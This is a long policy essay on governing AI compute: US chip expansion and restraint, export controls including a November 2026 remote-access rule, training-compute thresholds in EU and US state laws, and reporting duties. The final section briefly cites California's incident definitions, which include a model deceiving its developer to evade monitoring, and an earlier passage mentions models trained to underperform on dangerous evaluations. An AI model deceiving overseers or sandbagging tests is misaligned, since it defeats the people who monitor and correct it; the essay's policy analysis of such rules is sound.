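The American government has mostly favoured expansion. In March 2025 President Trump asked Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, how the United States could become the "unrivaled world leader" in technologies such as AI. Two months later the administration announced a partnership with the United Arab Emirates that included a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) supports much of this policy but would attach more conditions. It recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, supplying less powerful computing to partner countries, and enforcing export controls more strictly.

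CNAS's central claim is that a lead in AI reinforces itself. The country with the most compute can train the best models, run them for more users, and carry out the experiments that make the next models cheaper to train. But leads appear easier to copy than this claim implies. CNAS itself reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with about the same performance and far less access to chips. Heffernan also relayed an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation already erases about half of a 13-month lead.

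People who worry about AI safety sometimes support expansion because a lead could give developers time for safety work. A country 13 months ahead could, in principle, spend some of those months on testing and still finish first. But companies train the models, and an American lab with a large lead over DeepSeek may have another American lab right behind it. In the race model, the distance to the nearest competitor determines the level of safety. A national lead therefore gives time for safety work only if the government makes its own companies slow down or the companies agree among themselves to do so, and few advocates of expansion propose either.

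The security argument for expanding is that if AI improves weapons, intelligence and cyber operations, a state with too little compute may be unable to defend itself, and a rival's promise is poor protection. This is why, in both games, a state does better to build if its rival builds. The argument is a good reason to avoid falling far behind but a weaker reason to go far ahead, particularly if foreign spies can steal the resulting models, since their government would then benefit from chips it never bought.

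Expansion can also improve a state's bargaining position. In the prisoner's dilemma, two states get 2 each without an agreement and 3 each with one. Suppose one state builds first, so that without an agreement it would now get 2.5 and its rival 1.5. If they split the gain from a deal equally, the early builder gets 3.5, half a point more than it would have got without the lead, and the rival gets 2.5. This advantage lasts until the rival builds too, which restores the original terms after both have spent more. The rival may also refuse to sign anything that makes its inferior position permanent. A state may also build to claim a larger allowance under the future limit, but whether this works depends on the baseline that negotiators choose.

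The economic benefits are the least speculative part of the case for expanding, since customers were already paying for scarce chips in 2026. But most of those benefits come from running models, and a government can allow more of that while restricting the largest training runs. CNAS's own plan partly separates the two, since it would give partner countries enough computing power for useful applications while keeping frontier development at home. The economic argument is therefore much stronger against a limit on all chips than against a limit on training.

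### The case for restraint

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States could start slowing frontier AI development before any international agreement. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. They say the government could already require American companies to slow down, with little preparation. They answer the usual objection, that China would catch up, by arguing that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal.

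The reply is correct but incomplete, as a simple example shows. Suppose American and Chinese labs each normally make twelve months' progress in a year, and half of the Chinese progress comes from copying American work. If American labs slow to half speed, the copied half slows with them. Chinese labs then make nine months' progress, six of their own and three copied, while American labs make six. China has slowed by a quarter, but a six-month American lead has still shrunk to three months. The share of progress that comes from copying is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured it well. The lead would never shrink if the share were 100%, while an American slowdown would hardly affect China if it were 10%.

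On those numbers, the United States could go at half speed for about two years before China caught up. That fits Lifland and colleagues' recommendation to begin pacing at home and move to international pacing as early as possible. Their proposal gives up part of the lead to gain time, which would be a bad trade if no agreement followed.

A second argument for restraint is that when one country builds, its rivals build in response. CNAS reports that China is putting close to $100 billion into its chip industry through a state fund, and warns that relying too heavily on export restrictions encourages other countries to develop alternative supply chains. It is hard to say how much of that money China would have spent anyway, and responding to export restrictions isn't quite the same as responding to American construction. The argument also depends on the rival's payoffs, because a rival with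 prisoner's dilemma payoffs will build regardless of what others do, while one with assurance payoffs may be waiting for a sign that it can safely hold back.

Investment also creates opponents of later limits, especially if the American tech giants spend more than their cash flow and have to borrow. A company that has borrowed to build a data centre needs the revenue from it, as do its lenders and the town that depends on its taxes, so all of them will have a reason to fight a law that leaves the building half empty. How hard they fight would depend on the kind of limit. A cap on the size of training runs would let the owners go on selling inference, but a cap on chips below the number already installed would threaten the investment itself. Chips also lose value quickly as better ones arrive, so a limit announced several years ahead would cause smaller losses than a sudden one.

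Slower compute growth would also allow more time for safety work. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, or 25-fold in two years. At 2.5 times a year, the same growth would take about three and a half years, or 18 months longer. But algorithms improve as well. CNAS cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months. If that continued, labs would take about 2.7 years to reach the capability they would otherwise have reached in two, a delay of eight to nine months. The delay may be longer, because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms, and a limit would leave them with less of it.

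Even an eight-month delay could matter a great deal to a team trying to understand how a model fails. But some safety work requires the model itself, so a pause before anyone has built it gives those researchers little to study. A delay is also less useful if companies spend it stockpiling chips for a sudden jump afterwards, which they could do under any rule that restricts training but not chip purchases.

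### Export controls: reducing a rival's compute

A state that wants a larger lead over a rival can add compute of its own or deny compute to the rival. For people worried about total capacity, denial has the advantage of widening the gap without adding chips to the world, at least when the refused chips are never made. In a shortage, the manufacturer will make them anyway and sell them to another buyer.

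The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, introduced its main controls on advanced AI chips for China in October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies the controls on the grounds that China wants to use the chips to develop AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The 2023 rules also required a licence for chips sent to other countries for entities headquartered in China or Macau.

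It was unclear whether these rules covered rented computing. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, and that data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the same hardware. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not apply to such a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS authority over remote access. The bill had not become law when BIS acted on its own.

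The United States meanwhile both tightened and loosened its export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which capped chip exports to most of the world and controlled the weights of some advanced models. It was the closest any government had come to imposing compute allowances on other states. The Trump administration never enforced it. A year later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed export policy for certain chips sold to China, including Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory. In May 2026 BIS tightened controls again with guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

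### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The BIS (2026) announcement of its rule on rented computing, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is dated 15 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the public filing to 16 November, and the rule's publication and entry into force to 19 November. As an interim final rule, it applies while the agency collects comments, which it will do until 19 January 2027.

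The central provision is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's similar figure of 750.

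A cluster of 760 H100s is tiny compared with a frontier cluster. At the 40% utilisation assumed in the earlier example, it would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. AlphaFold 2's training took at most 10^23 operations, which the same cluster could perform in about four days. The rule therefore stops a Chinese lab from renting a frontier cluster at any one provider without a licence, but still lets it train small specialised models.

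Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes several details of the rule that close obvious loopholes. Sites that operate as a single pool count together. The rule also covers a data centre that rents to a company outside China that is training models for a Chinese one. Suppliers must find out whether a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, and if the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes the supplier knew. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. A Chinese company could perhaps still rent 700 chips from each of many unconnected providers, which would be awkward for one large training run but adequate for a lot of inference.

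The rule covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre in Malaysia starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold, it needs permission even though its chips arrived lawfully, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), existing providers have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. That puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. In December 2026 it was too early to say how much computing Chinese companies would lose, and nobody had a reliable count of how much they were renting.

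The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The exemption for American companies shows how closely American policy links denial and expansion, since an American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia while its local competitors wait for permission.

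The legal basis for restricting remote access looks uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported the remote access bill, apparently because it believed it needed a new law to regulate this. BIS now maintains that its 2023 wording, "for an entity", already covered chips bought mainly to provide computing to a Chinese company, and it advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Companies that relied on the agency's earlier advice will presumably object.

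The administration was divided. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. In ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), Trump acknowledges tension between the Treasury and Commerce departments and suggests that the Commerce Secretary may have delayed the related restrictions on one chip buyer to avoid a "blow up" with China.

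China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to the state newspaper Global Times (2026). On the day it took effect, Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen and called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. So the rule did not end talks about safety in its first few days, but it may still make restraint harder to agree on. In the assurance game, each side holds back only if it expects the other to do the same, and a government that has just lost access to chips has some reason to think its rival is trying to get ahead.

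## Setting a compute threshold

The American remote-access rule is based on the number of chips in a data centre, whereas laws meant to make AI models safer usually set a threshold on the number of operations used to train a model. A government can adopt such a threshold without any agreement with its rivals. Its drafters must decide what to count, how high to set the threshold, what happens when a model passes it, and who may change it later.

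### Estimating a training run

Developers can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, using a rule of thumb:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (also called weights) in the model, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model learns from. Processing one token takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more per parameter.

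A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

These numbers are close to those of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The cluster of 100,000 H100s in the earlier example could finish the run in ten or eleven days.

The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in a "mixture of experts" model are a fraction of the total. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full 671 billion in the formula would give 6 × 10^25, eighteen times too much, and would wrongly place the model above the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

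### What to count

The formula covers pre-training, the long first run in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples and train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. If a law counted only pre-training compute, a developer could stay under the threshold by doing less pre-training and more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

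California's law, SB 53, closes that gap. According to the copy in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a model's total compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has almost the same wording. The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that a model has written, according to a passage of the AI Act quoted by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

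Generating synthetic data can add a lot to the compute counted toward a threshold. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens to train its successor. Generating text takes only 2 operations per parameter per token, because the parameters aren't being adjusted, so the total is 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The successor would be four fifths of the way to the EU threshold before its own training began. The California and Illinois definitions don't mention synthetic data, so a developer there could argue that producing it isn't training.

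A model can also cross the threshold late if its developer keeps training it. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would reach 10^26 if its developer used another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, possibly long after the first release.

The rules differ for companies that modify somebody else's model. In California, the duties fall on a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, so a company that lightly fine-tunes a rival's very large model is not a frontier developer. Illinois left out the words "has used, or intends to use", which leaves a little more room for dispute. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company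 doesn't know the original figure and the model is above the EU threshold, the test is a third of the threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The difference between 8-bit and 16-bit operations also affects limits on hardware. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had one threshold for models and another for clusters, which was 10^20 operations per second plus fast networking. At peak speed, reaching that figure takes about 101,000 H100s on 16-bit numbers and about 51,000 on 8-bit numbers.

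### Where to put the number

Biden's order, now revoked, introduced the first compute threshold, and American states have kept its number of 10^26 operations.

| Law | Training compute above which a model is covered | Test of the developer's size | The 3.6 × 10^25 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Covered |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Not covered |
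| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Not covered |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Not covered |

The three state laws are deliberately similar. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois law largely tracks the other two. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three together a de facto national standard, since frontier developers will want to operate in all three states. The governor of Illinois signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026).

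The EU also has a lower threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that can generate text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP, and its provider has some basic duties. The 10^25 threshold is for models with "systemic risk".

The two main thresholds reflect different ideas about whom to regulate. When EU lawmakers settled on 10^25 FLOP, existing models such as GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10^25, had already passed it. The American threshold was about five times GPT-4's compute, and no known model had reached it, so it was aimed at the next generation. Some campaigners proposed a much lower limit, with a moratorium on training above 10^24. The main drawback of a low threshold is that it covers so many models. Pistillo and colleagues count two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by the time they wrote, most of them of no interest to a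 safety regulator.

There is a good argument for setting the threshold below the level that causes concern. Better prompting, tools and fine-tuning can improve a finished model as much as training it with 5 to 30 times more compute would, according to research that Pistillo and colleagues cite. A government worried about what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could do would need a threshold between 3.3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP to catch every model that might reach the same capabilities. Models with published weights may need a lower threshold too, because other people can keep training them and the developer can't take them back.

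A separate threshold for a dangerous speciality is hard to draft. The biological threshold in Biden's order applied to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. A developer could have trained on every known protein sequence and avoided the threshold by including them in a larger, more varied dataset. AlphaFold 2 would have fallen below the threshold in any case, because its training used less than 10^23 operations.

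### What passing the threshold triggers

In California and Illinois, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model regardless of its capabilities. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 has "high impact capabilities", but the provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. This allows a regulator to correct mistakes in both directions, but it also leads to more disputes.

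These laws mostly require developers to assess risks, publish documents and report incidents. None forbids a training run because of its size. A badly chosen threshold does more harm when the consequences of crossing it are heavier, so one that only requires a company to fill in a form can be low and fairly crude. But if a government turned the EU's threshold into a cap, it would prohibit models of GPT-4's size, which developers were already selling in 2023.

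Legislators can also set more than one threshold. The proposed US Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have asked developers of smaller models to register and run benchmarks, while developers of larger models would have needed a safety plan and a permit before training. Some duties can begin before anyone knows how well a model works. California's definition, for example, covers a developer who has started training a frontier model. The 6ND estimate makes this practical because developers can tell from their own plans whether a model will cross the threshold.

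### Why some laws add a revenue test

A compute threshold also works as a rough test of wealth. Under the earlier assumptions, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, which few universities or start-ups could spend on one model.

A fixed compute threshold covers more companies as compute gets cheaper. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that compute per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year. At that rate, a training run that costs about $140 million would cost about $38 million five years later, and the law would reach much smaller companies without being amended. A statute should not rely on shortages like the one in 2026, which pushed up chip rental prices for a while.

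Legislators have tried two remedies, a cost test and a revenue test. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, covered a model only if its training compute had also cost more than $100 million. SB 53 uses the developer's revenue instead. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has to publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents, but only a developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before has to write and follow a full safety framework. The legislature's stated aim was to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". New York's legislature passed a bill with a cost test in June 2025, and amendments agreed with the governor later replaced it with a revenue test.

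Revenue is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train one of the largest models in the world and face only the lighter duties. The affiliates clause would help if a rich parent company controlled the start-up, but not if the money came from many minority investors. A test based on spending would catch this company, but it would also give companies a reason to classify their spending as something else.

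### Who may change the number

The European Commission can raise or lower the EU threshold through a delegated act, and can add other indicators. Ansari points out that the AI Act has no automatic formula for adjusting the threshold, and cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. Biden's order gave the Secretary of Commerce a similar power.

The American states have kept the decision with their legislatures. In California and Illinois, state agencies advise on changes to the definitions, but the legislatures can ignore the advice. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. Illinois's emergency management agency will include any recommended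 changes in a yearly report, first due by January 2029.

Legislators can be too slow to update a compute threshold, though as elected officials they have a good claim to decide whom a law covers. Two and a half years will pass between the signing of the Illinois law and that first report. If developers become three times as efficient every year, as is commonly estimated, they will then need only about a sixteenth of the compute to build an equally capable model. Pistillo and colleagues suggest letting an agency change the threshold first and take comments afterwards, as BIS did with its remote-access rule. They also cite a survey in which American agencies were more likely to review their rules if the law set a definite interval.

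### How a fixed number loses its meaning

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g every year, that compute falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log g years. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would then need 10^25, so a developer could build it while staying well below the American thresholds.

| Improvement per year | Time until 10^25 does the work of 10^26 |
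|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 4 times | 1.7 years |
| 5.3 times | 1.4 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years |

The usual figure is about 3 times a year, which Barnett takes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. They estimated that the compute needed halves every 5 to 14 months, which gives the 5.3 and the 1.8 in the table. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about 4 in January 2025. Six is above all of these, but an estimate drawn mainly from pre-training may miss recent gains from reinforcement learning.

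Algorithmic progress also seems to depend on model size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the known improvements on small models and found much smaller gains than the usual figure implies. They attribute most of the difference to a few changes, above all the move to the Transformer, that help more as models get bigger. If so, small models have improved more slowly than the table suggests, and a low compute threshold may correspond to the same level of capability for longer than a high one.

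Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the 10^26 threshold as one meant to rise, so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. A threshold with that purpose has to rise because the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. One that marks a fixed level of danger has to fall. If both started at 10^26, after two years the first would be at 2.5 × 10^27 and the second at about 1.1 × 10^25, a difference of more than 200-fold.

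AGORA's text of SB 53 calls for a yearly review to keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier, which means raising the threshold. It also includes the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that new legislation may then be needed. A threshold fixed at 10^26 operations would soon fall behind the frontier, and could miss dangerous models trained with less compute. In 2025, the training run for Grok 4 already used about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times that threshold.

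### Distillation and compute spent on answers

Distillation gets around a threshold more directly. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 5 trillion tokens, and a new model with 30 billion parameters learns from them:

- Writing the material: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP
- Training the new model: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is 4.9 × 10^24, about half the EU threshold and a twentieth of the American one. The student would probably be weaker than its teacher overall, but it might come close in the subjects that the material covered. New York's legislature addressed this problem in its June 2025 bill, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute had cost more than $5 million.

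Operators can also get better answers from a model by letting it work longer. If the 400-billion-parameter model writes a million tokens of reasoning before it answers a question, it uses about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. That is a lot of compute for one answer, but it doesn't change the weights, and none of the thresholds in the table of laws includes it. A developer can therefore train a smaller model and make up for some of the lost capability by using more compute each time someone uses the model. Pistillo and colleagues list inference thresholds as a subject for further research. One difficulty is that the extra compute varies by use, so the same model could be above a threshold for one customer and below it for another.

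### Would a cap slow algorithmic progress?

A cap on compute would limit AI capability for longer if it also slowed the search for better algorithms. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI, tried to find out how much a cap would slow that search.

He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, including ones inherited from earlier models in the same families. Where the original paper for an innovation gave enough detail, he estimated the total FLOP of its experiments and the combined speed of the chips. The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is 2.5 million times that amount.

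Barnett then considered two kinds of cap, one on the total operations a researcher or company may use in a period and one on the speed of the hardware it may own. For each possible level of each cap, he counted how many of the 36 innovations would have fit under it. A quarter of them needed a negligible number of operations. One of these was ZeRO, a method of spreading a model over many chips, but its inventors needed hardware with a speed of 50,000 teraFLOP/s, about that of fifty H100s. A tight cap on hardware would have stopped their work, even though a cap on operations would have allowed it.

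About half of the algorithmic advances in the catalogue could have been developed even under very strict caps, such as eight H100s or the compute used for GPT-2 in 2019 (about 2 × 10^21 FLOP). Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks American export controls probably won't slow it in rival states, because those states already have enough hardware for this kind of research.

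The conclusion holds up well for the caps anyone is likely to propose, since even 10^24 FLOP is 500 times GPT-2's compute. It is less secure for strict caps. Losing half of all innovations is a substantial effect, and the count treats each innovation as equally valuable, so the blocked half may have contained the most important ones. The papers also leave out failed experiments, and some innovations needed much larger tests before anyone trusted them in a frontier model. However, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so the method exaggerates what a cap would have stopped. The catalogue doesn't cover reinforcement learning or the private work of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

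Caps may also have more effect in the future. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible number of operations, the compute used in experiments grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. On that trend, the median compute in 2028 would be around 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware around a thousand H100s. A cap at those levels might slow research but would be far below what frontier developers already used for single models in 2025.

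### The dispute over thresholds

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, argued that the existing thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. She pointed out that small models keep overtaking larger and older ones, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. If governments use thresholds at all, she wants them to adjust the thresholds as developers release new models and to use other measures of risk as well.

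Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, warning that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened a group of experts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A year after the veto, he signed a law that used the same threshold of 10^26 but differed mainly in what the threshold triggered.

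The best-known defence of a compute threshold is *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. They consider training compute the most suitable measure available for an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but they don't think it should determine what precautions a developer must take. Pistillo and colleagues reach nearly the same position, but Heim is one of those colleagues, so the agreement is only partly independent. The case for using compute is mostly practical. Developers can estimate it before training, regulators can compare it between companies, and at any given time, using much less of it usually produces a worse model.

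Defenders of compute thresholds concede that compute is an imprecise guide to risk and that the number needs updating. The two sides still disagree about whether a crude filter is better than none, and the answer depends on which models one is worried about. For large general-purpose models, the defenders have the better argument, because a developer whose model is caught by mistake has some extra paperwork, while the regulator learns early about a model that may be dangerous. For small specialised models, Hooker is right, and no compute threshold would help. At 10^23 FLOP, a regulator would have hundreds of harmless models to look at and would still miss a model like AlphaFold 2.

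Defenders of compute thresholds are also a little too confident that developers' figures can be checked. Billing records and chip counts could in principle confirm them, but Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on what developers report, with no independent technical means of verifying it. A company could report one long training run as two, or combine several models that are each below the threshold.

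### Alternatives

Capability tests directly measure the abilities people fear. Evaluators can give a model a standard set of problems (a benchmark) or try to make it do something harmful (red-teaming). Tests can also catch a small distilled model that used too little compute to cross a threshold. But they come after training, when the developer has already spent the money and thieves may be able to steal the weights. It is also much harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability than to show that it has one. Evaluators disagree about methods, and a developer who knows the test can train the model to do badly on the dangerous parts.

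Because of these weaknesses, tests are a poor replacement for a threshold, but they work well as a second stage. If compute determines which models evaluators must test, and the results determine how strict the precautions should be, an error in the compute threshold does less damage. The European Commission can close part of the remaining gap by designating smaller models, but it first has to learn that they exist.

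Another approach is to regulate the developer instead of the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for this and suggests annual spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. A company that spent more than the threshold would have duties covering everything it does, including distilled models, models it never releases and better algorithms. Efficiency gains wouldn't exempt it unless it also spent less. The state laws only partly follow this approach, because they use revenue to set how many duties a company has, but most of those duties still concern its frontier models. Like a compute threshold, a purely developer-based rule would miss a small group with a cheap and dangerous model.

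Legislators could also write the revision into the law. They could state the threshold in "effective compute", for example 10^25 FLOP at 2023 levels of efficiency, and adjust it each year, much as governments adjust pensions for inflation. Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. Estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, so two honest agencies could set thresholds that differ by a factor of more than eight after two years. A fixed review date, with a regulator able to change the threshold immediately, would be less elegant but easier to run.

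The regulator would also need to know whether to raise or lower the threshold. A law could have one threshold that rises as the largest models grow and carries the expensive duties, and another that stays low or falls and requires only notification and a basic test. The EU could adapt its existing rules to do this, because they already have tiers at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP and allow the upper one to be moved. An American state with a single threshold has to choose between raising it to keep pace with the largest models and setting it wherever a particular danger arises.

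## Requiring developers and cloud providers to report

To apply a compute threshold, a regulator must be able to find out which models have passed it. In December 2026 the European Union and California had reporting duties in force, and New York and Illinois had passed laws whose first duties begin in January 2027. The American laws use compute to define who must report, but don't require developers to report how much compute they used.

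### Designing a reporting duty

In a large training run, the developer knows what the model is for and roughly how many operations the training will take. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider knows how many the developer is using and for how long. The chip maker knows how many chips it delivered. Legislators have mostly put the duty to report on the developer, which knows the most but also has the most reason to misstate the figures. A report from the cloud provider or chip maker would help the regulator check them.

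The trigger for a report can be an event, such as an order for chips, the start of training or the release of a model. Reports on earlier events give more warning but are less accurate, because plans change. But a regulator that receives no report can't tell whether nothing happened or a company failed to report. Reports due on fixed dates remove that doubt, because companies have to report even when they have nothing to declare.

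A total in FLOP is hard to check by itself, but much easier if the developer also gives the number and type of chips, the dates of the run and the precision of the arithmetic. A report on chip stock would need to cover chips on order as well as those installed, since chips ordered today may not be running in a cluster for a year.

Companies will disclose more to an agency that keeps their reports confidential, but a confidential report to the US government does not reassure the Chinese government that American companies are restraining their AI development.

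The penalty has to be large compared with what a company gains by hiding something. Suppose a developer spends $216 million on a training run and thinks there is a 10% chance that a regulator would notice if it didn't report the run. A maximum fine of $1 million would then cost it $100,000 on average, or about 0.05% of the cost of the run.

### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. If the Commission discovers a model that the provider did not report, it can itself designate the model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*.

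The duty can begin this early because providers set aside compute in advance, according to the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The EU duty therefore reveals planned runs as well as completed ones. Providers must also keep technical documentation that includes training compute and time, which the Commission can request. The notification duty does not cover stocks of chips.

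The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider, including for supplying incorrect information, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, which is enough to affect its decisions.

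The main weakness is that the Act regulates models only when providers place them on the European market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. A company that trains a very large model for its own researchers, with no plan to sell it in Europe, therefore has a good argument that it doesn't have to notify anyone.

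### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. According to the text in AGORA, the report must include the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large developer, meaning one above the revenue threshold, must also summarize its risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. Training compute is not among the required contents. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

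Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request, but the office will publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027.

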